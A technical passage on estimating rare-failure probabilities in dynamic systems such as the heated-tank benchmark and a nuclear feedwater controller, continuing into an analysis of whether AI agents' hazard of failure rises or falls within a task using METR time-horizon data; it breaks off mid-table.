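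The gain depends on knowing how the system fails. The room fails when all three heaters are out, but the heated tank can fail in three ways. If an analyst increased only the rate at which pumps stick on, the sample would contain many overflows and almost no cases of overheating. The histories missing from the sample would have had very large weights, so the estimate would usually be too low and its apparent error too small. Chraibi and colleagues call this over-biasing, and recommend their method only for systems simple enough that analysts can identify the different types of history that lead to failure.

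### The interacting particle method

The interacting particle method selects among simulated histories while they are running, without changing the system's rates. It divides the observation time into short intervals. After each interval, the program copies histories that seem close to failure, drops those that seem further from it, and continues the resulting set. It uses weights to correct for this selection.

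Chraibi and colleagues found in 2019 that this method works badly for reliable plants because the copies do not spread out. The path is deterministic between events, so two copies of the same history stay identical until a component fails in one of them. In the heated tank's starting state, about 90 per cent of copies would still be identical after five hours.

Their improved version calculates the probability of the path with no random event only once and stores it. The program then simulates only copies that leave this path, drawing the time at which each copy leaves on the condition that it does leave. They proved that the variance of this method is never higher than that of the original.

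| System | Failure probability | Variance of the original method | Variance of the improved method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room with two heaters | 2.71 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 times plain simulation | 0.37 times plain simulation |
| Dam with two valves | 1.12 × 10⁻⁴ | About 30 times | About 4 times |

The improved method was 2.7 times slower than plain simulation on the room, which cancelled almost all of the gain. On the dam it was 11.8 times slower and about 40 times less efficient. This does not contradict the proof, which compares the two particle methods only with each other. Although Chraibi and colleagues had guessed the selection rule for the dam without tuning it, and both systems were small, these results give much less reason to use particle methods than the heated room gives for importance sampling.

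### Finite volumes as a check

Simulation results always contain random error, and a programming mistake can be hard to distinguish from it. A finite-volume scheme calculates the same probabilities without random numbers. It divides the range of the process variables into cells and, at each time step, balances the probability that enters and leaves each cell, as in the derivation of the equation for π.

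Goudenège presents an implicit scheme, which calculates the movements during a step from the probabilities at the end of the step. Suppose a pump has a failure rate of 0.02 per hour and the calculation uses one step of 100 hours. Using the probability at the start of the step gives 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1 for the chance that the pump still runs, which is impossible. The implicit formula gives 1/(1 + 0.02 × 100) = 0.33. The correct value is 0.14, so the step is too long for accuracy, but the result is still a valid probability. Large steps are useful for finding where a system settles in the long run.

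The drawback is that the program must solve for all cells together at every step. Goudenège points out that the coefficients do not change over time, so the program does the slow part of this calculation only once. In tests on models of internet traffic with a single process variable, the results approached those of a known exact formula as the cells became narrower.

The heated tank has two process variables and 64 configurations, so cells of 0.1 metres by 1 °C would give about 326,000 unknowns, which is manageable. The result would have no sampling error, but some probability would reach 100 °C too early. If the liquid warms by 0.3 °C in a step, the scheme moves 30 per cent of the probability in a 1 °C cell into the next cell, and 30 per cent of that moves on in the following step.

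Cartee, Farah and colleagues (2020) encountered similar smearing in a grid calculation in *Quantifying and Managing Uncertainty in Piecewise-Deterministic Markov Processes*. They reduced it by first working out which states could not reach the exit in time, no matter which switches occurred or when. Grid calculations and simulations have different kinds of error, so an analyst can trust a result more if both methods produce it.

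### How well does anyone know the rates?

All these methods take the rate function as given. De Saporta and Zhang say that the tank's designers chose the shape of a(θ) to make the failure rate very high in a hot tank. The factors of 1 at 20 °C, 20 at 0 °C and 80 at 100 °C were chosen, not estimated from failure records. That is fine for a benchmark, which is meant for comparing methods, but the tank's results are not evidence of how real pumps behave.

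The tank example can still show which assumptions matter. The table gives the probability of overheating after the valve has stuck off and the controller has switched off the pumps at 8 metres.

| Assumption | Probability of overheating |
|---|---|
| No temperature effect | 0.89 |
| Factor of 40 at 100 °C | 0.40 |
| Factor of 80, as in the benchmark | 0.30 |
| Factor of 160 | 0.26 |
| Factor of 80, but only a quarter of failed pumps stick on | 0.60 |

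Doubling or halving the factor at 100 °C has a modest effect, because in either case both pumps will probably fail before the tank gets that hot. Whether they stick on or off then matters more. The even split between the two gets much less attention than the temperature curve, but changing it to one in four doubles the result.

Cartee and colleagues show how to put bounds on the result when only a range is known for each transition rate. In the backward equation, each rate multiplies the amount by which its transition changes the probability of the outcome. The upper bound uses the highest allowed rate wherever a transition makes the outcome more likely and the lowest allowed rate wherever it makes the outcome less likely. The lower bound uses the opposite choices. This takes about as much work as solving the equation with known rates, while trying every combination of rates would require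 many separate solutions.

Their example is a sailboat that moves at speed 1 along a line of length 1. The wind reverses at random, at a rate between 1 and 4, and the boat has to reach either end before a deadline. If the boat is moving right, 0.25 from the right-hand end, with 0.25 time units left, it succeeds only if the wind does not change, which has a probability between 0.37 and 0.78.

With more time, a change of wind can help the boat when it is heading for the far end and harm it when it has almost arrived, so the extreme results come from rates that vary during the journey. If the true rates are fixed but unknown, the bounds still hold but are wider than necessary. Cartee and colleagues found that tighter bounds take a lot of computation.

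The bounds are simpler for the tank with the stuck valve. A pump sticking on always prevents overheating and a pump sticking off always makes it more likely, so the extreme results come from keeping each rate at one end of its range throughout. If the four rates (sticking on and sticking off for each pump) can be anywhere between half and twice their benchmark values, the probability of overheating is between 0.06 and 0.66, and running more histories would not narrow that range.

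## How does cell-to-cell mapping turn the process into a Markov chain?

Cell-to-cell mapping calculates the probability of every state of a system at once, without random sampling. The analyst divides the range of the process variables into cells and records only which cell the system is in, not its exact temperature or level. The system then has a finite number of states and moves between them in fixed time steps, which makes it a Markov chain. Tunc Aldemir, a nuclear engineer, brought the method to reliability in 1987 from the study of nonlinear dynamics, where researchers used cells to follow many trajectories together.

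In each time step, the flow carries some of a cell's probability into other cells, and components may fail. The analyst calculates the chance of each of these changes beforehand, then multiplies the current probabilities by the same set of chances at every step.

### The two factors and the update

NRC's *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, published in 2007, describes the calculation. Here p(i, c, k) is the probability that, after k time steps of length Δt, the components are in configuration i and the process variables are in cell c. The method assumes that this probability is spread evenly within the cell.

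The first factor describes the movement of the process variables. If the system starts in cell c′ with configuration i′, the chance that it is in cell c one step later is

G(c | c′, i′) = (size of the part of c′ that the flow carries into c during Δt) / (size of c′).

"Size" here means a number of degrees for a temperature, or an area for a temperature and a level together. Analysts usually estimate G by running a plant simulator from several points in each cell and counting how many runs end in each cell, so they can use the method even when the physical equations have no exact solution.

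The second factor describes the components. Each component m has a chance Hₘ of going from its old state to its new one while the process variables move from c′ to c. The factor for the whole configuration is the product over the components:

H(i | i′, c′→c) = Π Hₘ.

Over a short time step Δt, the probability of a transition is roughly its rate times Δt. The rates may depend on the cell, which is how temperature affects the pumps.

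The update adds up every way of arriving in the new state:

p(i, c, k + 1) = Σ H(i | i′, c′→c) × G(c | c′, i′) × p(i′, c′, k),

where the sum runs over every old configuration i′ and every old cell c′.

Suppose that the level in a tank rises by 0.25 m per step through cells 1 m wide, and that an open valve has a 0.01 chance of sticking in each step. One quarter of a cell lies within 0.25 m of its top, so G is 0.25 for moving up and 0.75 for staying. A tank with a working valve then has four possible states after one step:

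| After one step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Same cell, valve working | 0.75 × 0.99 = 0.7425 |
| Same cell, valve stuck | 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075 |
| Next cell, valve working | 0.25 × 0.99 = 0.2475 |
| Next cell, valve stuck | 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.0025 |

As in the first-exit calculation, any probability that enters a cell beyond a failure limit stays there, so the total probability in these cells after k steps is the chance that the system has failed by then.

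With the Markov chain, calculating a probability of 0.00001 takes the same work as calculating one of 0.1, whereas plain simulation needs more work for rarer events. The same chain also works for different starting conditions, because only the initial probabilities change.

### The spreading error

The method assumes that probability is spread evenly within each cell, which causes an error like the smearing in the finite-volume scheme. In the earlier example of the rising level, now without the valve, all the probability starts evenly spread in the first cell.

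| Steps | Share still in the first cell, true process | Share still in the first cell, chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.32 |

The chain's first step is correct. The tanks still in the first cell then all have levels in its upper three quarters, so a third of them should leave in the next step. But the chain keeps track only of which cell they are in, so it spreads them evenly over the first cell again and moves only a quarter of them. After four steps, the true process has moved every tank into the second cell, while the chain has 0.75⁴, or 32 per cent, still in the first cell, 42 per cent in the second, and 26 per cent in higher cells that no real tank has reached.

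The average level is correct in the chain, since on average a tank moves up one cell in four steps. The error is in the variation around the average. If the level has risen a distance d through cells of width w, moving a distance s in each step (with s no greater than w), the number of cells crossed follows a binomial distribution. The variance that the method adds is

d × (w − s).

The table shows the resulting standard deviation after the level has risen by 1 m.

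| Cell width | Rise per step | Added standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.25 m | 0.87 m |
| 1 m | 0.125 m | 0.94 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.25 m | 0.50 m |
| 0.5 m | 0.125 m | 0.61 m |
| 0.25 m | 0.25 m | 0 |

Shortening the time step without narrowing the cells makes the error slightly worse, because the calculation spreads the probability more often. The error disappears when the flow crosses a whole number of cells in each step. The level in the heated tank changes by 0, 1.5 or 3 metres an hour, so with 0.5 m cells and 20-minute steps it always moves a whole number of cells. The tank's temperature changes at a rate that depends on both the temperature and the level, so no single choice of step and cell size is exact for it.

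NRC argues that the even spread reflects real uncertainty about the plant, because the simulator and the measurements are imperfect. This is a fair reason to start with the probability spread over a cell, but a weaker reason to spread it again at every step, since the end of a 20-minute time step does not in itself make the level less certain.

### Rules for choosing cells and time steps

Setpoints and failure limits have to lie on the borders between cells. If the heated tank had a cell from 7.5 to 8.5 metres, the controller would switch the pumps off in one half of the cell but not in the other, and the chain's state would not specify which half the level was in.

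The time step also has a lower limit. NRC warns that if it is too short for the cells, the system may be unable to leave its current cell. This can happen when the simulator is started from only a few points. Suppose an analyst starts it at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 m above the bottom of a cell 1 m wide, and the level rises 0.05 m per step. None of the five points leaves the cell, so G is 1 for staying, and the level in the model never rises. With steps of 0.25 m, one point in five leaves, so G for leaving is 0.2 instead of 0.25.

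A long step causes the opposite problem, because the method lets components change state only at the end of a step. In the warming tank, hourly steps made the backup pump look too reliable.

The Markov property also requires that two systems with the same configuration and process variables move in the same direction. Suppose an analyst of the heated tank records only whether each pump is working or stuck, and not whether it is on. A tank at 7 metres with working pumps might then be filling after its last low-level signal or holding steady, and the chain would represent both cases by the same state. NRC expects sufficiently small cells to satisfy the condition for most systems. Here, smaller cells would not separate the two cases, and the analyst would have to add "on" and "off" to the configuration.

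Aldemir (2007) questioned a more basic assumption, made by both probabilistic dynamics and its cell-based version, that the possible paths form measurable sets, meaning sets with a definite size. If they don't, the share of a cell that lands in another cell has no clear meaning. Using a simplified model of a boiling water reactor, he showed that the assumption may fail for systems that matter in nuclear engineering. He also illustrated how this affects the accuracy of the discrete calculation and proposed guidelines for choosing the time step and the cells.

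### The continuous-time version

Tombuyses and Aldemir presented a continuous-time version in 1996, using the heated tank as their example. One can derive a chain of this kind directly from the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation by adding up each of its terms over a cell. Let P(i, c, t) be the probability of configuration i and cell c at time t, with one process variable that rises through cells of width w. If the probability is evenly spread, its density in the cell is P/w, and the equation becomes

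dP(i, c, t)/dt = [fᵢ(lower edge) P(i, c−1, t) − fᵢ(upper edge) P(i, c, t)]/w − λᵢ(c)P(i, c, t) + Σⱼ p(j→i | c)P(j, c, t).

The first term is the transport term, written as the probability that enters the cell through its lower edge minus the probability that leaves through its upper edge. The rates λᵢ(c) and p(j→i | c) are averages over the cell. The equation describes a continuous-time Markov chain in which a move to the next cell is a random event, like a component failure, with rate fᵢ/w. As the cells become narrower, the equation approaches the Chapman-Kolmogorov equation.

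The continuous version needs no time step, and components can fail at any moment. But because s is effectively zero, the added variance takes its largest value, d × w. The warming tank heats from 20 to 70 °C in exactly five hours. With cells of 10 °C, the chain would replace those five hours with the sum of five random waiting times averaging one hour each, so 37 per cent of tanks would reach 70 °C within four hours. With cells of 1 °C, about 7 per cent still would, although no real tank heats that fast.

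The effect on failure probabilities is smaller, because the average time spent at each temperature is correct. The backup pump's chance of failing before the shutdown is 0.340 with cells of 10 °C and 0.358 with cells of 1 °C, while the correct value is 0.361. Both results are too low because the waiting time is random, and a wait shorter than average lowers the chance of failure more than a wait longer by the same amount raises it.

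Zhang and colleagues compared their heated-tank curves with those of the 1996 version but give no figure for the difference. The case of the tank with the stuck valve is simple enough to calculate by hand, and the probability of overheating is 0.30. A continuous-time chain with temperature cells of 5 °C gives 0.32. This error is unsafe because the chain underestimates the probability of overflow: in every history that wrongly ends in overheating, a pump should have stuck on and filled the tank.

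### The number of states

A modest grid for the heated tank divides the level into 20 intervals and the temperature into 20, giving 400 cells. Each of the three components has four states (on, off, stuck on and stuck off), giving 4³ = 64 configurations. The chain therefore has 400 × 64 = 25,600 states.

A full table of transition probabilities would have 25,600 × 25,600 entries, about 655 million. Most of them are zero, because in one short step the tank's state can reach only nearby cells. If it moves less than one cell width in each direction, it can land in at most four cells, and each component either stays as it is, sticks on or sticks off. Each state therefore has at most 4 × 27 = 108 nonzero entries, for a total of under 2.8 million, which a laptop can handle easily.

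The count grows quickly with more process variables or narrower cells. A third variable with 20 cells would bring it to 512,000. For systems with many components, analysts also have to reduce the number of configurations.

### The feedwater controller trial

The largest documented test of the method used a digital controller for the water supply of a steam generator in a pressurised water reactor plant. Nuclear plants were replacing analogue controls with digital ones, and the regulator wanted to know how to include the digital controls in its risk calculations. Researchers from Ohio State University, the University of Virginia and the company ASCA described the system and the method in the 2007 report and published results in 2009 in the NRC's *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies*.

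The controller should keep the water within 2 inches of a set level. It counts as failed if the water rises more than 30 inches above that level or falls more than 24 inches below it. The researchers simulated one day in which the reactor's power rose from 70 to 78 per cent over eight hours, stayed there for eight hours, and fell back over the last eight.

| Part of the system | States | States after merging |
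|---|---|---|
| Main and backup computers together | 15 | 3 |
| Main valve controller | 8 | 5 |
| Bypass valve controller | 8 | 5 |
| Pump controller | 8 | 5 |
| Pressure-difference controller | 6 | 4 |
| Power supply of the controllers | 2 | 2 |
| All combinations | 92,160 | 3,000 |

States that affect the water level in similar ways were merged. For instance, in nine of the fifteen computer states, the controllers keep using the last output.

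The model treated the water level much more coarsely, with only three ranges (too low, allowed and too high) and time steps of eight hours, so the whole day took three steps. The researchers started their simulator from three levels inside the normal band, because an even spread of starting levels over the 54-inch allowed range would have made little sense for a controller that normally keeps the level within 2 inches.

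| | Level too low | Level too high |
|---|---|---|
| Probability during the day | 0.00050 | 0.00075 |
| Share from the main valve sticking | 67% | 89% |
| Share from loss of the controllers' power | 23% | Not among the ten largest |
| Share from frozen computer output | 8% | 10% |

The main valve is the leading cause of both high-level and low-level failures, and when it sticks determines which one follows. If it sticks while the power is rising, it supplies too little water for the new power, and the level falls. If it sticks during the steady period or the decline, it supplies too much once the power drops, and the level rises. The rise lasts 8 hours and the other two periods last 16 hours together, so a stuck valve contributes 0.00033 to low-level failures and 0.00066 to high-level ones.

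The outcome also depended on the starting level. In another analysis by the researchers, a valve that stuck during the rise in power could lead to high water instead of low if the level started 1 per cent below normal, presumably because the valve would then be open wider than usual when it stuck.

The trial tested the dynamic part of the method only in a limited sense. The consequence of a failure depended on the state, but the valve's failure rate was constant whatever the water level. Three single failures accounted for 98 per cent of the probability of a low water level. Most of the 7,740 low-level sequences that the method found involved combinations of failures with tiny probabilities.

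As a check, a second team analysed the same controller with the dynamic flowgraph methodology, which uses tables to link each variable's state to the states of the variables that influence it. For low water during the rise in power, the two methods gave 0.000419 and 0.000415. For high water, the second team first got 0.00033 because it had covered only failures during the decline. After adding the steady period, it got 0.00067, compared with 0.00074 from cell-to-cell mapping for the corresponding hours. The teams worked separately but used the same description of the controller and the same failure data, so their agreement supports the logic of both models but is little evidence that the rates are right.

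The NRC describes the numbers as demonstrations. The model covered one controller over one day of operation and left out software design errors, and it estimated only a modest contribution to the risk of core damage. The 2007 report had already identified the acceptability of the failure data as the hardest problem to solve. *Probabilistic risk assessment modeling of digital instrumentation and control systems* (Aldemir, Guarro and colleagues, 2010) presents the two methods as a supplement to traditional risk assessment. The trial used them this way, feeding the controller's failure probabilities into the event trees of an existing plant study.

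### Running the chain backwards

So far the chain has run forward from a known start. An analyst may instead want to start from a failure and find out how the system got there. The transition probabilities allow this. If the system is in state (i, c) after k + 1 steps, the probability that it was in state (i′, c′) one step earlier is

H(i | i′, c′→c) × G(c | c′, i′) × p(i′, c′, k) / p(i, c, k + 1).

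Repeating this for each earlier state traces the paths back to the start.

Consider a small invented example with three level cells: normal, high and overflow. In each step, the valve may stick with probability 0.01, after which the level rises one cell per step. The pump may stick at full speed with probability 0.002, after which the level rises two cells per step. Components change state at the end of a step, as in the method, and we ignore the chance that both fail. After three steps, the tank has overflowed with probability 0.0140. One step earlier it was in one of three states:

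| State after two steps | Probability | Share of the overflows |
|---|---|---|
| Already overflowed | 0.0020 | 14% |
| High level, valve stuck | 0.0100 | 72% |
| Normal level, pump stuck at full speed | 0.0020 | 14% |

Going back another step shows that every overflow in the second row began with a valve that stuck in the first step, because a valve that stuck later has not had time to fill the tank.

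NRC had no feasible algorithm for searching backwards from failure states in a model as large as the feedwater controller's, although such a search is possible in principle. Each failure state has many possible predecessors, each of those has many more, and several sample points represent every cell. The researchers therefore ran the chain forward from the normal operating range, recorded the event sequences, and sorted them by outcome. The flowgraph method could search backwards, but only through three or four time steps.

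The spreading error also affects a backward search. In the rising tank, the chain puts 0.4 per cent of the probability four cells up after four steps, while a real tank needs at least twelve steps to get that far. A backward search from the fifth cell would therefore list the first cell, four steps earlier, as a possible origin. An analyst who trusts the list would look for a cause in the wrong period, so the paths need checking against a simulation of the actual flow.

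## Does an AI agent become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on?

In the plant models, an analyst picks the failure rates and calculates what follows from them. Nobody has a table of failure rates for AI agents, so researchers count how often agents succeed and try to infer the hazard from that. Most of this work uses one dataset, which METR collected for a different purpose, and researchers have drawn conflicting conclusions from it.

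### METR's time horizon

METR gives agents a suite of software tasks that skilled people have also attempted against the clock. The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, or an expert's estimate if METR has no reliable times. An agent typically attempts each task six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

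Here t is human time, and h is the agent's 50% time horizon, the human time at which the curve predicts success in half of all runs. The curve is log-logistic, and its slope β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

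S(t) falls from 1 towards 0, so one can treat it as a survival function and calculate a hazard per minute of human time. But this hazard doesn't describe how the risk of failure changes during a single task, because the one-hour and two-hour points on METR's curve come from different tasks. In the warming tank example, the hazard at both hours is for the same tank.

### Ord's constant hazard

Ord's model treats a long task as a chain of subtasks, where failing any one of them fails the whole task. If an hour's work is equally risky whether one counts it as a single subtask or as sixty one-minute subtasks, then the hazard per human minute must be constant, and the probability of success must decline exponentially with task length.

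Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon, the task length in human time at which it succeeds in 80 per cent of runs, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because 0.8³ is about one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best AI model, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord considered this within the margin of error.

A constant hazard did not fit the people in METR's data so well. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 0.4 per cent at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25 per cent, which is the value for six hours.) Their actual rate was above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but also that the curve may mix people of different ability. He added in a footnote that a similar mixing effect could occur with AI agents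 if some tasks are riskier per minute than others.

### Hamilton's falling hazard

Hamilton (2026) replaced the exponential curve with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k),

in which s sets the time scale and the shape k sets the direction of the hazard. The hazard is constant if k = 1, rises with time if k is above 1, and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people.

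The choice makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a horizon of one hour:

| Human time of the task | Success, constant hazard | Success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

With k = 0.6, the hazard at one hour is about half the hazard at ten minutes. The estimates of k for all the models were significantly below 1, which persuaded Ord to abandon the assumption of a constant hazard.

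Hamilton was more cautious. He wrote that human time and difficulty are basically the same thing in METR's data, and that the Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's log-logistic curve, doing better for seven models and worse for seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared the curves by predicting each family of similar tasks from the others, and also found the two about equally good. A log-logistic curve with one slope for all agents did best. The Weibull and log-logistic curves diverge where there are few data. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is one twentieth of the log-logistic figure.

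METR's note also suggests one source of the low values of k. Agents occasionally fail at very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the curve became much steeper and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. In a survival model, a shallow curve corresponds to a falling hazard, so a few failures at trivial tasks may explain part of Hamilton's result.

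### What a mixture of tasks does to the hazard

A numerical example illustrates the objection that the curve mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a hazard of 0.1 at every step, and half are hard, with a hazard of 0.5. These are path hazards, meaning the hazard of a single run given its own history, and they never change. The marginal hazard is the average path hazard over all runs still going.

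| Step | Hard tasks among the runs still going | Marginal hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 15% | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.10 |

After three steps, the marginal hazard has fallen from 0.30 to 0.16, because most of the hard tasks have already failed and those still running are mostly easy. An observer who did not know there were two kinds of task would conclude that the agent gets more reliable as it works. Statisticians call such an unobserved difference frailty.

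The effect can make the marginal hazard fall while both underlying hazards rise. If both grow by 10% at every step, each is a third higher by step 4, yet the marginal hazard falls from 0.30 to 0.19.

Zhao works out which hazards could produce METR's curve. The model gives each task its own fixed multiplier, Z, on a Weibull hazard with a common shape k, and assumes that the multipliers have the same distribution at every task length. A log-logistic curve with slope β can then come from any k equal to or above β, but not from a smaller one. With β = 0.8, for example, a falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2) can all produce the same curve, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. The curve can rule out a hazard that falls steeply, but it can never rule out that the hazard rises.

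β is above 1 if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two horizons are 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of almost exactly a quarter. Taken at face value, the ratio that Ord cited in support of a constant hazard fits a rising hazard just as well.

Zhao also simulated tasks whose hazards were constant but differed from task to task, and fitted a Weibull curve as Hamilton had done. The estimated shape was 0.53, which implies a falling hazard, although no task's hazard fell. Statistical significance does not rule out this error, because the estimate correctly describes the average over tasks but not any individual task.

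### What two runs of the same task add

Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs at one-hour tasks. It might have a 50 per cent chance at every task, or it might always solve half of the tasks and never solve the rest. With one run per task, the two cases look the same. With two runs per task, both runs succeed 25 per cent of the time in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

Real agents are somewhere in between. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, grouped runs by AI model and METR task. In 83 per cent of the groups, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60 per cent if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and how long the task takes a human.

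Zhao uses this agreement between runs to estimate k. In Zhao's model, a task with multiplier Z has an accumulated hazard of Z(t/s)^k, so one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with probability exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). Doubling the accumulated hazard has the same effect as making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/k), since

2(t/s)^k = (2^(1/k) × t/s)^k.

This is true for every Z, so it is also true for the average over tasks. If S₂(t) is the probability that two runs of the same task both succeed, then

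S₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

On a time axis where each unit is a doubling, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k. If k = 1, an agent completes a one-hour task twice in a row as often as it completes a two-hour task once. If k = 2, the equivalent single task takes 1.4 hours, and if k = 0.5, it takes four hours. For a curve with β = 0.8 and a horizon of one hour, the probabilities at one-hour tasks are:

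| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Constant, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Rising, k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

METR reports that, on tasks that take humans about as long as GPT-5's time horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded in about half of its runs at the mixed tasks, two runs of the same task would both succeed with a probability of about 0.4. A constant hazard with β = 1 would give 0.33, so this rough check somewhat favours a rising hazard.

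Inferring whether the hazard rises or falls does not require assuming a Weibull form. Zhao proves that if the hazard averaged from the start of a task never rises, the shift between the two curves is at least 1 everywhere. A shift reliably below 1 is therefore evidence against both a constant and a falling hazard.

### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this method to both of METR's public releases of run data. The first has 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and the second has 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. They share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, so they are not independent. Zhao left out runs with fatal errors, tasks with a single run, and models with fewer than 60 remaining tasks, which left 33 models in the first release and 20 in the second. Zhao computed the 95% intervals by resampling whole families of tasks.

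The interval for 1/k did not lie entirely above 1 in any of the 626 usable combinations of a model and a way of selecting or weighting the data. Zhao therefore found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task, but the result doesn't rule that out.

The results for the strongest models go further. Zhao counts a model as "frontier" if its 50% horizon is at least 100 minutes. The first release has five of them, and for all five the interval lies entirely below 1. These are the estimates from pairs of runs that METR started in different batches:

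| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Estimated 1/k | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 100 | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.76 |
| o3 | 107 | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 121 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 132 | 0.43 | 0.16 to 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 195 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 0.61 |

For GPT-5, completing a task twice in a row is about as hard as completing a task 1.2 times as long once. Its estimated 1/k is 0.30, which gives k = 3.3 and means the hazard rises steeply. For o3 and GPT-5, the slope of the single-run curve was slightly above 1, which also implies a rising hazard in Zhao's model. For the other three models, the evidence for a rising hazard comes from the repeated runs.

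The results from the second release are mixed. Using all pairs of runs, the interval lies below 1 for nine of the ten frontier models. Only five of the ten have enough runs in different batches, and o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex are the three of these with intervals below 1. The first release also includes o3 and GPT-5. When Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts, none of the ten intervals lay below 1. Zhao could estimate intervals for six models using only tasks whose human times were expert estimates, and none of those lay below 1 either. In the first release, three of five intervals still lay below 1 when only tasks with measured times were used.

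Zhao notes that another analysis of the same runs, by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, supports the same conclusion on average. The horizon at which four runs in a row succeed was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the single-run horizon, which corresponds to a 1/k of about 0.6. Merlet Echavarría was studying reliability and did not consider the hazard within a task.

### What the result assumes

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
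|---|---|
| Runs of the same task are independent, or at least runs in different batches are | If runs tend to succeed or fail together, the hazard seems to rise when it doesn't |
| The spread of difficulty between tasks is the same at every length | The shift formula fails, in either direction |
| The single-run curve is log-logistic | The estimate may be off by an unknown amount |
| The number of runs, their timing and the removal of crashed runs do not favour certain tasks | The estimate may be off; in Zhao's examples the hazard seems to fall more than it does |
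| The mix of task sources does not change with length in a way that matters | The estimate may be off in either direction |
| Errors in the human times do not create the pattern | Random error in measured times makes the hazard seem to rise less than it does |
| A two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues | k no longer describes the hazard within a run |

METR's data cannot confirm any of these assumptions. Zhao also gives each interval separately, without correcting for the large number of them.

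The assumption that runs are independent is the most obvious weak point. METR launches many runs together on the same infrastructure, and a server problem could make all of them fail, which would look like a task that the agent can never do. Comparing pairs from the same batch with pairs from different batches gave no sign of this, but in simulations the test detected a real correlation of 0.1 only 5 to 13 per cent of the time. Correlation alone would have to be at least 0.57, which is high, to overturn the first release's all-pairs result for a frontier model. The smallest such value in the second release is 0.26.

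Results from Nguyen and Fithian cast doubt on the log-logistic curve. They let the relation between human time and difficulty take any smooth rising form, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty grows roughly with the logarithm of human time. Their two statistical models predicted held-out tasks better than the log-logistic curve on all twelve measures they used.

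This would imply a hazard close to zero between minute 2 and minute 30 and higher afterwards, which fits neither Ord's constant hazard nor a Weibull shape. An agent with a constant hazard and a ten-minute horizon would succeed at 87 per cent of two-minute tasks but only 13 per cent of 30-minute tasks. The correction matters most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and Zhao's frontier models have much longer horizons. Zhao also tried dropping the log-logistic curve, but the resulting intervals were too wide to support any conclusion.

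The human times are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29 per cent of them are expert estimates, and METR found that only about 80 per cent of such estimates are within a factor of four of a task's true length. Most of the times for the longest tasks are estimates. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. This could be why the results in the second release differ between measured and estimated times, but Zhao does not settle on an explanation.

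The last assumption in the table matters most for hazards, and METR's definition of a task counts against it. METR would treat a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because anyone could split the work. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers new problems, so the first hour need not resemble a one-hour task. If a task's difficulty for an AI model grows faster than the time a human needs to do it, k will be above 1 even if the agent's chance of failing stays the same throughout the task. Zhao concedes that METR's data fit both this explanation and a rising chance of failure.

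Zhao, the sole author, reports that AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, and that Zhao checked the proofs and results. A reader can confirm the shift formula in a few lines, but other researchers have not yet reproduced the estimates from the runs.

### Different tasks in each length group

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks of different lengths for *Beyond pass@1* and tested ten open models on them in 23,392 runs. They sorted the tasks into four groups by the estimated time a person would need. Each group has 33 tasks in software engineering, 33 in web research and 33 in document processing. Each model attempted each task three times under each of two scaffolds. The table shows the results for the simpler scaffold, averaged over the models. The last three columns give the share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance.

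| Human time | Runs that succeeded | Software | Web research | Documents |
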